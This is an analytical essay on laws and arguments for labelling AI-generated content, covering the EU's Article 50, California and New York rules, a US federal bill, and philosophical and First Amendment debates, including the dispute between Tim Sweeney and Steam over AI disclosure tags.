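The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 with practical steps for meeting these duties, and the guidelines followed on 20 July. Independent experts drew up the Code, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Providers that sign it agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand, and to test both before releasing a system. The Code also encourages them to give users the option to add a visible label. Deployers that sign agree to place an icon or label where people will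 notice it immediately.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies will have to explain how their own measures meet the law and can expect more requests for information. Authorities may also consider a company's adherence to the Code when setting a fine.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Deployers had no extra time, though they do not have to label deepfakes made or text published before 2 August. The labelling rule does apply to AI-written text on public affairs that they publish now, even if it was generated before that date.

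National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rules, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small one with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

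### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. In a statement from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that worked on the marking part of the EU Code credited the California law with helping them define and negotiate their rules.

California's original law applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An amendment, SB 1000, took effect less than two months later, on 30 September. It removed the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible disclosure, as its text on CalMatters (2026) shows. The hidden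 disclosure must now identify the provider and the system, give the time, and state whether the system created or altered the content. The law exempts minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and colour adjustment, and does not cover AI-written text.

In the amendment's findings, legislators warned that people lose trust when the visible information about a work conflicts with the hidden information. For example, a photograph might carry a "Made with AI" caption while its metadata records only a small edit. Removing the visible option avoids this conflict, but people then need software to see any of the information.

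Platforms will soon have to provide some of that software. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect the embedded data and show it to users. These platforms include social networks, search engines and file-sharing services with more than two million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) records that a companion law on platforms' handling of the data also passed on 30 September. In August, when it was still a bill, Morgan Lewis expected it to make platforms preserve the data when users download a file. That would address the loss of provenance records from copies, which happens to images on LinkedIn.

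### Synthetic performers in advertisements

New York and California also have much narrower laws on advertisements with synthetic performers, which are realistic digital people who are not recognisable as anyone in particular. An advertiser might use one to play a satisfied customer.

New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. It applies to businesses that make an advertisement for their goods or services and actually know that it contains a synthetic performer, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed law*. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* explains that the law requires disclosure even when the synthetic performer is in the background, but not for a digital copy of a celebrity, because other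 laws cover copies of real people.

California's governor signed a similar law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. It applies only if the synthetic performer has a prominent role, such as demonstrating the product or narrating the advertisement. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) requires a notice similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer". The law covers voices as well as figures, whereas New York's definition refers to visual and audiovisual performances, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'*. A synthetic voice in a radio advertisement would therefore need a notice in California but probably not in New York.

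California exempts AI translation of a human performer from its notice requirement. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the advertisement uses the performer in the same way as the work does. Legislators described the notice as a "purely factual commercial disclosure", a phrase meant to satisfy constitutional limits on compelled speech.

In both states, an advertisement with an AI-written script and an AI-generated background needs no label if real people perform in it. The laws protect viewers from mistaking a synthetic performer for a person, and the duty to label depends little on how much of the advertisement AI made.

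### The federal bill and rules in Asia

The United States could also adopt a national rule. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require providers to add both a visible label and a machine-readable one to images, video and audio, but only if AI materially changed the content's meaning and a reasonable person would believe that AI had not generated it. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 24 June, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

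The provider would embed the visible label, so it would appear whether the user was a company or a private individual, closing the gap the EU leaves for personal deepfakes. Large platforms would have to show that the content was AI-made and could not remove the machine-readable disclosure. AI-written text would remain unlabelled, although a working group would recommend ways to detect it and record where it came from.

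Since 1 September 2025, China has required both visible and metadata labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, under rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). India's government proposed in October 2025 that labels cover at least 10% of an image's surface, and issued its final rules in February 2026. Rijo reports that labels are now mandatory for at least some advertisements in both countries.

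Advertising platforms have started to collect the information these laws require. In July 2026 Google introduced a setting for advertisers to declare AI-made material, and Google automatically flags anything made with its own generative advertising tools. An advertiser may therefore have to say whether an advertisement contains AI-made material even if the law where the advertisement appears does not require a label.

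### Marks on human-made work and false claims

Neither Article 50 nor the American laws and bill above would require a novelist, musician or programmer to mark work made without AI. California comes closest with its rule for cameras and other recording devices. Morgan Lewis explains that, from 2028, manufacturers must let users include provenance disclosures in what they record, and must include them by default. Photographs and recordings would then carry evidence that they came from a device, while AI-made files would carry evidence that they came from a generator. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, and the disclosure identifies a device rather than a human author. The law has no similar rule for a handwritten manuscript or hand-coded library.

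Makers who choose a human-made mark must still avoid misleading their customers. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service. The European Commission mentions this ban when discussing AI-driven services such as chatbot subscriptions, where the use of AI may itself be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose.

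A book sold with a false "human authored" logo looks like a similar case, especially if the publisher uses the logo to attract buyers. But a court would have to decide what the logo meant and whether human authorship is one of the book's main characteristics. A precise mark, such as one that rules out AI-generated text, is easier to enforce than a vague one because a court can compare how the work was made with the mark's rules.

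The directive covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would probably not help someone who downloaded a free library from a hobbyist on the Godot forum and later found that its "100% Manually Coded" tag was false. The forum's moderators would have to deal with the false tag.

California's general false advertising law prohibits untrue and misleading advertisements, and SB 1050 leaves that law's remedies in place. A seller who advertises AI-made work as human-made could therefore break the false advertising law without using a synthetic performer.

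The federal bill would go further for images, video and audio. The current U.S. Senate text would bar anyone from helping to falsify or evade a required AI label by knowingly adding false information about the origin of AI-made content, if this was meant or likely to deceive. A false "human-made" mark on a realistic AI image could break this rule. The bill would also ban knowingly distributing human-made content with a false AI label for financial gain. Courts could award up to $25,000 for a violation, and triple that for repeat offenders. Federal and state officials could sue, as could AI providers and large platforms harmed by a violation. The bill does not give the same right to artists whose work is falsely labeled as AI-made.

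The federal bill does not cover text, so it would not apply to a false "human-written" mark on a novel. This gap is awkward because authors' organisations are among the most active promoters of human-made marks. Their members would have to rely instead on general consumer law and the organisations' control over their logos.

The European and American rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Work covered | Who must act | Form of label | Main exemption |
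|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden marks | AI-made or AI-altered audio, images, video and text | Provider | Machine-readable | Source code and standard editing |
| EU, deepfakes | Realistic AI images, audio and video | Deployer | Visible or audible | Personal use |
| EU, text | AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Visible | Human review with editorial responsibility |
| California, AI Transparency Act | AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio | Provider, and large platforms from 2027 | Machine-readable, which platforms must show to users | Minor modifications |
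| California, SB 1050 | Advertisements with a prominent synthetic performer | Whoever creates and publishes the advertisement | Clear notice | Advertisements for films, games and similar works |
| New York | Advertisements with any synthetic performer | Business that knowingly creates the advertisement | Conspicuous notice | Copies of recognisable people |
| US AI Labeling Act (bill) | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Provider and large platforms | Visible and machine-readable | Internal research and development |

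## The argument that unlabelled AI work deceives

Lawmakers put the duty to label on AI-made work mainly because people may otherwise mistake it for something else. The moral argument behind this choice has three premises:

1. People take unmarked work to be human-made.
2. Whether it is human-made matters to them.
3. The maker of an AI-made work knows that they are mistaken and can correct them cheaply.

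The argument concludes that makers of AI-made work should disclose how it was made, while human makers need not, because people already assume, correctly, that a person made their work. The argument also relies on the principle that people who offer something should correct a false belief about it if the belief matters and is easy to correct. Most people accept this in ordinary trade. Someone selling a house that floods every winter should tell a buyer who views it in July, even if the buyer never asks.

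In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen compares AI-made work to hidden defects. Many jurisdictions require whichever party can most easily identify a defect to disclose it. A company knows whether it used AI to generate an article, while its readers would have to rely on costly and often inaccurate detection.

In Viljoen's main example, the publisher does more than omit a label. In April 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy introduced an AI tool that turns reporters' work into new articles, and wanted to publish them under the reporters' names. One executive said human bylines would show "authority" on Google and so raise the articles in search results. A byline on an article the reporter did not write is close to a plain false statement, which is wrong whatever readers assume about unmarked work. The three premises are needed for the harder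 case, where an AI-written article has no byline and no label.

The argument applies to AI makers and not to human makers because people assume that unmarked work is human-made. If they came to assume that it was AI-made, an AI maker could stay silent without leaving anyone with a false belief. People would then be wrong about unmarked human work, but its makers would have less of a duty to correct them, because the mistake would mostly hurt the makers themselves, who could lose credit or sales. The argument would no longer support AI labels, but it would not make human-made marks compulsory either.

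The change could also be gradual. A viewer who thinks a picture has a one-in-three chance of being AI-made is misled less by a missing label than one who never considers the possibility. The experiments on implied authenticity suggest that people still take a missing label as some evidence that a picture is authentic, at least when other pictures have one.

### Turing's red flag

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a disclosure law years before convincing image generators and chatbots were common. He named it after Alan Turing and Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh's law would require autonomous systems to be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He compared this to a Californian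 law requiring toy guns to be clear or brightly coloured in public so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones.

Most of Walsh's examples are systems that act, such as self-driving cars, phone assistants and poker bots. A poker player would want to know that an opponent never tires and calculates odds perfectly. Walsh was less sure about finished works, and called them a grey area. The Associated Press was already using software to write most of its reports on American companies' earnings. Walsh wanted to know whether a person or a computer had written a text, because knowing would affect the emotional response. People might not care whether a computer compiled a table of share prices, but might want to know whether one wrote a football report or a piano piece in the style of Chopin.

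Walsh also anticipated that if self-driving cars became better drivers than people, the public might want human drivers to carry a sign, as learners do today. Walsh thought the same law would achieve this, since any unmarked car would have a human driver. Society might also repeal the law once AI systems were normal, much as Britain dropped its red flag requirement in 1896. Walsh's case for AI labels was therefore partly a case for caution while people adjust to the new technology.

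Walsh thought that the 1865 law restricted motor vehicles more than safety required, and noted that the railways profited from it. Human artists and writers likewise stand to gain if AI labels put buyers off. That is a reason to check that a label corrects a mistake buyers actually make, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What people lose by not knowing

The philosopher Sarah Fisher argues in *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024) that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label AI-generated content because people have two kinds of interest in identifying it: an epistemic interest in believing what is true, and an expressive interest in properly valuing what other people create and say.

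The epistemic argument works best for pictures and recordings. A camera responds mechanically to light, so people have good reason to trust photographs more than drawings, even allowing for some touching up. In the past, a realistic picture was usually broadly accurate, but AI can generate realistic pictures of things that never happened. If people learned to distrust every realistic picture, they would reject true ones as well, and anyone caught on a genuine recording could call it a fake. Labels help people direct their doubts at the AI content.

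In principle, this argument supports a label only where a reasonable viewer could believe the picture is real. Fisher would not require one for a lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, but would for a picture of Truss in a lettuce suit. If platforms can't make that distinction in practice, Fisher would rather they labelled all synthetic content than none.

Text is a harder case, because no device records events in words and people write plenty of falsehoods too. Fisher argues that language models make different mistakes from people. Readers can often guess why a person might lie or exaggerate, but a model may invent a citation without any motive. A reader who knows that a model wrote the text can therefore check the citations. This argument may not last, because it depends on models having typical errors that readers have learned to look for. Fisher accepts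 that the case needs regular review as the technology becomes more reliable.

The expressive argument applies even to work without errors. Most people would probably admire Picasso's *Guernica* less if they learned that AI had generated it, because they partly admire the artist's skill and response to events. Fisher concedes that this argument is fairly weak, because appreciating a picture wrongly does little harm and most posts are not art.

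Political opinions matter more. If bots rather than citizens wrote a wave of posts calling for proportional representation, readers may reasonably give the posts less weight, since bots don't vote or live under the resulting government. Fisher also worries that readers who can't tell people from models will stop expecting sincerity from anyone. Assertions and promises would then no longer work, because both depend on that expectation. Fisher calls this risk speculative.

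Fisher makes a large exception for people who adopt AI text as their own. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a post and stands by it has made it part of their expression, so the argument from free expression no longer supports a label. The EU's exemption for text under editorial responsibility has a similar rationale. But organised campaigns could exploit the exception. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", which works through verified human accounts and makes grassroots activism harder to distinguish from automated influence. If a thousand real people each post a paragraph that a model wrote for them, each may believe it, but readers will still overestimate how many people arrived at the view independently.

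Most of Fisher's reasons show that people should be able to tell AI-made content from other content, which a reliable mark on human-made work would also let them do. The case for labelling AI work in particular rests on the trust people already place in realistic pictures and sincere-sounding text, because a viewer who trusts a picture has no reason to look for a mark showing that a person made it.

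### Buyers who prefer human-made work

Deepfakes are an easy case for the deception argument because they give people false beliefs about the world. A novel or a title sequence makes no factual claim, so it is less obvious that hiding AI's role in it harms anyone. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (2025), the legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor takes up this question, beginning with *Secret Invasion*, a Marvel series from June 2023. Most viewers saw nothing unusual in its opening credits until the director mentioned that AI had generated the visuals. Many then called the use of AI unethical or lazy, and Marvel responded that AI was only one of the artists' tools and had replaced nobody's job.

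The pictures were the same before and after the admission, so the viewers were reacting to how Marvel had made them. Noti-Victor calls such reactions process preferences and identifies three sources. Some buyers object to AI replacing human workers. Others value the authenticity of human creation. Fans feel attached to a particular artist, and an AI imitation of that artist's voice or style exploits the attachment.

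Producers have two financial reasons to hide AI use. Disclosure may put buyers off, and it can also weaken copyright, because American law protects only human authorship and anyone may copy much AI-generated material. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose AI-generated content to the Copyright Office, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*. A producer who has already done this honestly has little basis for claiming that it is too expensive to work out what to tell the public.

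Noti-Victor acknowledges that a preference alone does not create a right to information. Some readers might want to know a novelist's religion, but a publisher has no duty to tell them. Noti-Victor therefore adds an argument about what art is for. People use books, songs and pictures to understand themselves and each other, through a kind of dialogue between a human author and a human audience. When AI authorship is undisclosed, the audience responds to a human author who doesn't exist. This makes the case for disclosing whether a human made a work stronger than the case for disclosing most other facts about it. The argument has more force for a serious novel than for a soap advertisement, and readers who only want to be entertained may not feel they have lost anything.

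Noti-Victor is concerned with AI that generates the creative heart of a work rather than assists with it, and so does not want a notice for every use of AI. Copyright law already draws a similar distinction. The distinction comes close to a rule for deciding when a work needs a notice.

Noti-Victor thinks a legal mandate would be the most thorough remedy, but also sees a role for voluntary provenance tracking or certification. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, could act against particular omissions that mislead buyers, but it has so far focused its AI enforcement on other matters, according to The Regulatory Review.

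Noti-Victor considers intellectual property law perhaps the most politically feasible route. A defendant in a copyright case could argue copyright misuse if the owner had claimed an entire work as human-made when AI had generated part of it. If the court agreed, the owner could not enforce the copyright, even in the human-made parts. This would make hiding AI use risky for a film studio with valuable rights. The defence would do little to deter someone who uploads hundreds of AI-generated novels and never plans to sue.

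### Objections

*Automated Propaganda* (2025), a philosophy paper on political content, argues against legally required labels because the threat from coordinated disinformation campaigns, the main motivation for such laws, appears overstated, and because labels are unlikely to improve political discussion. Whether a bot or a language model produced a message is politically relevant information, and people reason very poorly about such information. For example, a voter might use an AI label as an excuse to dismiss an accurate criticism of a favourite candidate, but forgive the same label on a message from the candidate's own side.

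This is a serious problem for the argument that labels improve public debate. It is less damaging to the claim that hiding AI use deceives people, because people can be entitled to a fact even if they will use it badly. The paper opposes only legal requirements, whereas Fisher wants platforms to enforce the duty, so the two positions are compatible. If a label made discussion worse, a platform could drop it far more easily than a legislature could repeal a law.

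Another objection is that writing doesn't need a label the way food does. Shoppers need a list of ingredients because they can't see what is in a sauce, but readers can see every word of an essay, judge it directly and stop reading if it is bad. On this view, people may think and write with whatever tools they like, as long as they take responsibility for the result, and a compulsory label intrudes on how they think.

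The claim that work can be judged without knowing who made it is persuasive for a mathematical proof or a philosophical argument, which is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. It is much less persuasive for a restaurant review, because nothing in the words shows whether the writer ate there. The quality of a long report may also become clear only after an hour of reading, whereas readers can see a label before they start. Losing readers punishes careless writers only if they have a reputation to lose, and someone writing anonymously can start again under another name.

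Steam, the game store run by Epic Games' rival Valve, requires developers to disclose certain uses of generative AI. In November 2025, according to Futurism, Epic's Tim Sweeney made a more dismissive comparison by asking why the store should not also make developers disclose their brand of shampoo. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* replied that customers are supposed to make informed decisions. That reply is insufficient, since it would also justify the shampoo notice if enough customers asked for one. Viljoen's answer has the same weakness. Viljoen thinks the law should not question why consumers want to know whether food is genetically modified or a product is American-made, and that it should treat human authorship the same way.

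A better reply is that shampoo has no effect on the game or why anyone buys it, while AI may have made the art and dialogue that players are paying for. Sweeney's other statements support this reply. In the same discussion, he accepted that AI tags are relevant to art exhibitions, because they disclose authorship, and to marketplaces where buyers need to know who holds the rights. He later called Steam's notice a "Scarlet Letter" that makes players try to "kill the game", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam to make studios*. The complaint may show that players are prejudiced, but it also shows that AI use matters to them in a way that shampoo does not. Sweeney's stronger argument is that nearly all future games will involve AI, which challenges the assumption that players take an unmarked game to be human-made.

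Programmers can fairly ask why AI help needs a notice when copied code does not. They have long pasted in fragments from forums and other projects, often without fully understanding them. Many open-source licences do require anyone who reuses the code to keep the original author's copyright notice, but that notice is meant to credit the author, not to warn users.

Copied code may come from a project that other people have tested and used, while a model's output can be new and untested. But a programmer who pastes in a forum answer without understanding it creates the same risk as one who pastes in a model's answer. If the aim is to protect users from code that nobody understands, a notice saying "I have not reviewed this" would be more useful than an AI label, because it applies wherever the code came from.

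### Five test cases

The premises give different results for different kinds of work.

| Work | Do people assume the named person made it? | Does it matter to them? | Is AI disclosure owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's book by a ghostwriter | Often not | Somewhat | No AI to disclose |
| Retouched photograph | They assume the scene was real | Yes, for news and evidence | Only if the change misleads, with or without AI |
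| Memoir written by AI from the subject's notes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Love letter written by AI | Yes | Very much | Yes |
| Code library written by AI | Increasingly uncertain | Yes, if they must maintain it | Yes, where users expect a human author |

Ghostwriting is the standard counterexample, since American law has never required publishers to reveal it. It may differ from unlabelled AI work because many readers already suspect that celebrities don't write their own books, so not disclosing a ghostwriter misleads fewer of them. Noti-Victor also considers AI authorship a different problem from ghostwriting. If art is a dialogue between people, a ghostwritten book still puts the reader in dialogue with a person, although not the one on the cover. That defence is weaker when readers care who that person is. Fans who buy a singer's autobiography for the singer's own words have reason to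 feel cheated by a human or an AI ghostwriter, and people may accept human ghostwriters more widely only because they are used to them.

With photographs, what matters is usually whether viewers are misled about the scene. Ordinary retouching tools can produce the same result as AI tools, as in PetaPixel's Istanbul test. The deception argument therefore supports labelling misleading changes made with either kind of tool, but not harmless ones.

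Readers of a memoir believe that the events happened and that the voice is the subject's own. If the events are invented, the book deceives them even if a person wrote every word. If the events are true and AI turned the subject's notes into prose, readers are wrong only about the voice, but the voice is part of what they pay for in a memoir. A line in the acknowledgements would easily correct the mistake.

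The AI-written love letter meets the first two premises best, yet no labelling law discussed so far would require a visible label on it. The recipient assumes that the sender chose the words, and values them for that reason. Disclosure costs little money but could ruin the letter, which suggests that the sender should write a worse one unaided. Fisher's exception for adopted text doesn't resolve this case, because the sender may mean every word and the recipient would still have a false belief about the effort behind it. A letter ghostwritten by an eloquent friend would mislead just as badly, and labelling it human-made would be accurate but wouldn't correct the belief that the sender wrote it.

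Users of a code library care less about the effort that went into it than about who can fix it. Experienced programmers may already expect that AI wrote some of any new library, in which case the lack of a label doesn't deceive them. The newcomer on the Godot forum may not expect it. An author who posts there can't know which kind of reader will download the library, and adding a one-line notice is easier than finding out.

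### Can American law compel a label?

In the United States, a law that requires a label compels speech, so it must satisfy the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use to judge such laws.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
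| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so a case often turns on which standard the court picks.

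*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) closely resembles the deception argument. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ordinary readers would not know the difference, even though it mattered to them, and the lawyer could have explained it in a sentence. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the explanation.

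*International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) concerned a label about how a product was made, which Vermont required on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state defended the requirement by citing consumers' interest and their right to know, and did not claim that the milk was unsafe. A federal appeals court ruled against Vermont because "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. The court suggested that interested shoppers buy from producers who volunteer the information, which in effect means labelling the hormone-free milk and leaving the rest unmarked. Judge Pierre Leval dissented, arguing that Vermonters had substantial concerns about health, biotechnology and the survival of small dairy farms.

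An AI label on a novel closely resembles Vermont's milk label if its only purpose is to satisfy readers' curiosity. But in 2001 the same court upheld a Vermont label for lamps containing mercury and limited *Amestoy* to laws that serve only curiosity. A state could defend an AI label as preventing deception, which is also the basis for the FTC's powers. The International Center for Law & Economics explains that liability for deception ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. "Material" corresponds roughly to the premise that human origin matters to people, and "likely to mislead" to the premise that they assume unmarked work is human-made. A state would therefore need evidence like Noti-Victor's, which shows that consumers see hidden AI authorship as deceptive.

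*Zauderer* has become harder to rely on since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres. The court refused to treat a disclosure related to abortion as "uncontroversial", and companies now make similar objections to disclosures on other subjects. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Texas from requiring warnings on food with any of 44 ingredients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Law Requiring Food Warning Labels Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief in the case, reports that the judge found the warning too controversial for *Zauderer*. The warning referred to disapproval by foreign authorities without naming the ingredient or giving their reasons. Courts can therefore block even food labels, the usual model for AI disclosure, if the labels warn shoppers instead of listing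 the contents.

A dispute over AI training data shows how unsettled the law is. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer* because the law was too far removed from misleading advertising. Bernal also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company has appealed, and California told the appeals court that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

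States have lost several cases over AI labels on election material. In August 2025 a judge struck down a Californian law that let people post deceptive AI-made parodies about elections only if they labelled them. The judge found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). In January 2026 a judge struck down Hawaii's disclaimer law after a challenge by the satirical site Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the judge thought there were less restrictive ways to protect elections.

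Montana required disclaimers on AI-generated advertisements that attacked a candidate or party within 60 days of an election. In September a judge found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The ruling protects only the former lawmaker who sued and his political action committee (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). Still, it casts doubt on the view of two scholars interviewed in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, who had considered mandatory labels the most effective way to police false political speech within the First Amendment.

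However, political speech has the strongest protection, and all three laws targeted messages based on their subject. Viljoen argues that a duty to disclose AI-generated articles would be easier to defend because it would apply regardless of the article's content. But Viljoen expects political and entertainment content to have stronger protection when the audience has no contract with the supplier.

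Compelled AI labels are legally safest in advertising. New York's notice for synthetic performers corrects the mistaken belief that a performer is real, which may affect what viewers buy. The court that decided *Amestoy* also covers New York, so the state would do better to defend its law as a remedy for deception than as a way to satisfy curiosity. That defence would weaken if most viewers came to expect synthetic performers, because the notice would correct fewer mistakes and the state's case would look more like Vermont's in *Amestoy*.

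## The argument that AI is now the baseline

The case that unlabelled AI work deceives people gets weaker as people come to expect AI. The baseline argument holds that they should expect it already. It has two premises:

1. A label should mark a departure from the norm.
2. AI involvement is now the norm in a given field, such as programming or game development.

If both premises are true, people should presume that unlabelled work involved AI, and only human-made work should carry a mark. Someone could accept both premises and support removing AI labels without supporting human-made marks. Tim Sweeney, for example, argues that game stores should drop their AI tags, which would leave players with no labels at all.

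### Three meanings of "norm"

"Norm" can refer to what is common, what people expect, or what people think is proper. On many motorways most drivers exceed the speed limit, and regular drivers expect it, but speeding is still illegal. Ghostwriting is common in celebrity memoirs, but a reader who doesn't know that won't expect it.

The number of labels a scheme needs depends on how common AI is. Whether a missing label misleads people depends on what they expect, and whether makers take an AI label as a plain description or an accusation depends partly on what people think is proper.

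The baseline argument usually moves from evidence that AI is common to a conclusion about what people expect or should accept. The Godot user who wanted to mark only hand-written code used AI's place in a developer's toolkit to argue for what a missing tag should mean. But a newcomer who downloads code may not know that programmers now commonly use AI. The inference that using AI is acceptable because it is common is even weaker, since people often disapprove of things that most people do.

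Defenders of AI labels can make the opposite mistake. In reply to Sweeney, PC Gamer's *Epic boss Tim Sweeney thinks stores like Steam should stop labelling games* and Techdirt pointed out that plenty of studios avoid generative AI. Neither gave a figure, and one studio's principled refusal doesn't show how many others refuse.

### Marked and unmarked words

Linguists call the plain or default member of a pair of words *unmarked*, and the member with an extra element or a narrower meaning *marked*. "Lion" is unmarked and can refer to an animal of either sex, while "lioness" is marked and refers only to a female. "How old is she?" is likewise a neutral question, even about a baby, but "How young is she?" suggests that the speaker already considers her young.

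The default can change. Every guitar used to be acoustic, so nobody needed the phrase "acoustic guitar" until electric guitars became common and players had to specify the older kind.

Labels on creative work can have a similar effect. The phrase "AI-generated novel" implies that novels are ordinarily written by humans, whereas "human-authored novel" suggests that a novel without that description might have been written by a machine. This is why a Godot user feared that a "100% Human" tag would make AI look like the normal way to write code.

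The guitar example makes the fear look somewhat exaggerated, because the instruments changed before the phrase appeared. A human-made mark could still speed up the change if it appeared while AI work was rare, since people would wonder why anyone needed it. Authors who adopt the mark therefore risk making readers expect AI in unmarked books, but not necessarily making them approve of it. Shoppers who look for organic carrots expect pesticides on the rest, but they don't like pesticides any better for it. Labelling both kinds of work, as itch.io does, avoids treating either as the default.

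### Tim Sweeney and Steam

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to describe their use of generative AI, and each game's Steam page shows much of the developer's description. In November 2025 Matt Workman, a cinematographer and motion capture specialist, called on Steam and other digital shops to drop the label. Sweeney agreed, arguing that "AI will be involved in nearly all future production".

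That is a prediction, whereas the tag describes a game on sale today. Junghun Lee, Nexon's chief executive, had recently claimed that every game company already uses AI. GamesRadar+'s *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures* reports that many developers publicly rejected his claim.

Sweeney gave an economic reason for the prediction in June 2026, in PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games*. Many games cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and bring in only tens of millions. Sweeney thinks the number of players has stopped growing, so studios have to make better games more cheaply for the players they already have. A start-up with 100 employees also has to compete with Fortnite, which Epic has spent nine years and billions of dollars improving. Sweeney argued that such companies will go out of business without AI tools.

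By November 2026 Sweeney was more emphatic, telling GamesBeat that teams that refuse AI will be "left behind" because nobody can compete with a rival that makes the same game four times as efficiently, or soon perhaps ten times. Sweeney was referring to large-scale development and made an exception for independent developers, where there will always be "specialties and niches", according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's AI disclosure is "unfair to developers"*. Steam sells games by both independent developers and the largest studios, so even if Sweeney is right about the studios, a player can't presume that any given game on the store involved AI.

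The economic argument gives good reason to think AI will be common in big productions, but it doesn't show that players expect AI in the games they buy. PC Gamer's interviewer recalled that viewers were excited about a new Crazy Taxi game until, ten minutes later, people noticed the AI disclosure and the mood flipped. If those viewers had already assumed the game contained AI work, they would have learned little from the notice. Some may have suspected it and disliked the confirmation, but that would still suggest they thought using AI was improper.

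Much of Sweeney's later criticism is about this disapproval. In October 2026 he called the disclosure a "political statement" that Valve forces developers to write, for a "hate mob" to use against them (GamesRadar+'s *Still mad at Valve for Steam's AI disclosures*). In November he said the tag was guilt by association because it links AI with bad games.

These complaints fit poorly with the claim that AI is the norm. If nearly every game carried the tag, it could not single anyone out, so the stigma depends on many rival games not having it. Sweeney could reply that the stigma will fade as AI spreads. That is coherent, but his case for removing the tag today would then rest on fairness to developers who use AI, and the claim that AI is normal would add little to it.

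Ayi Sánchez, a Valve artist giving a personal view, compared removing the tag to removing the ingredients list from food. Workman replied that badly labelled food can harm people but art can't (GamesRadar+, *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients"*). Workman also complained that Steam's rule was so broad that it covered any developer who used Gmail, Slack or Microsoft Office, because all three now include AI features.

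Valve answered that last complaint, intentionally or not, when it revised its form in January 2026. Valve now acknowledges that many development tools have AI built in and says that efficiency gains from them are "not the focus", according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Developers must still disclose AI-made content that players see or hear, such as artwork, sound, story and translated text. They must also disclose AI-made content in store pages and marketing, and anything that AI generates during play, as Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* explains.

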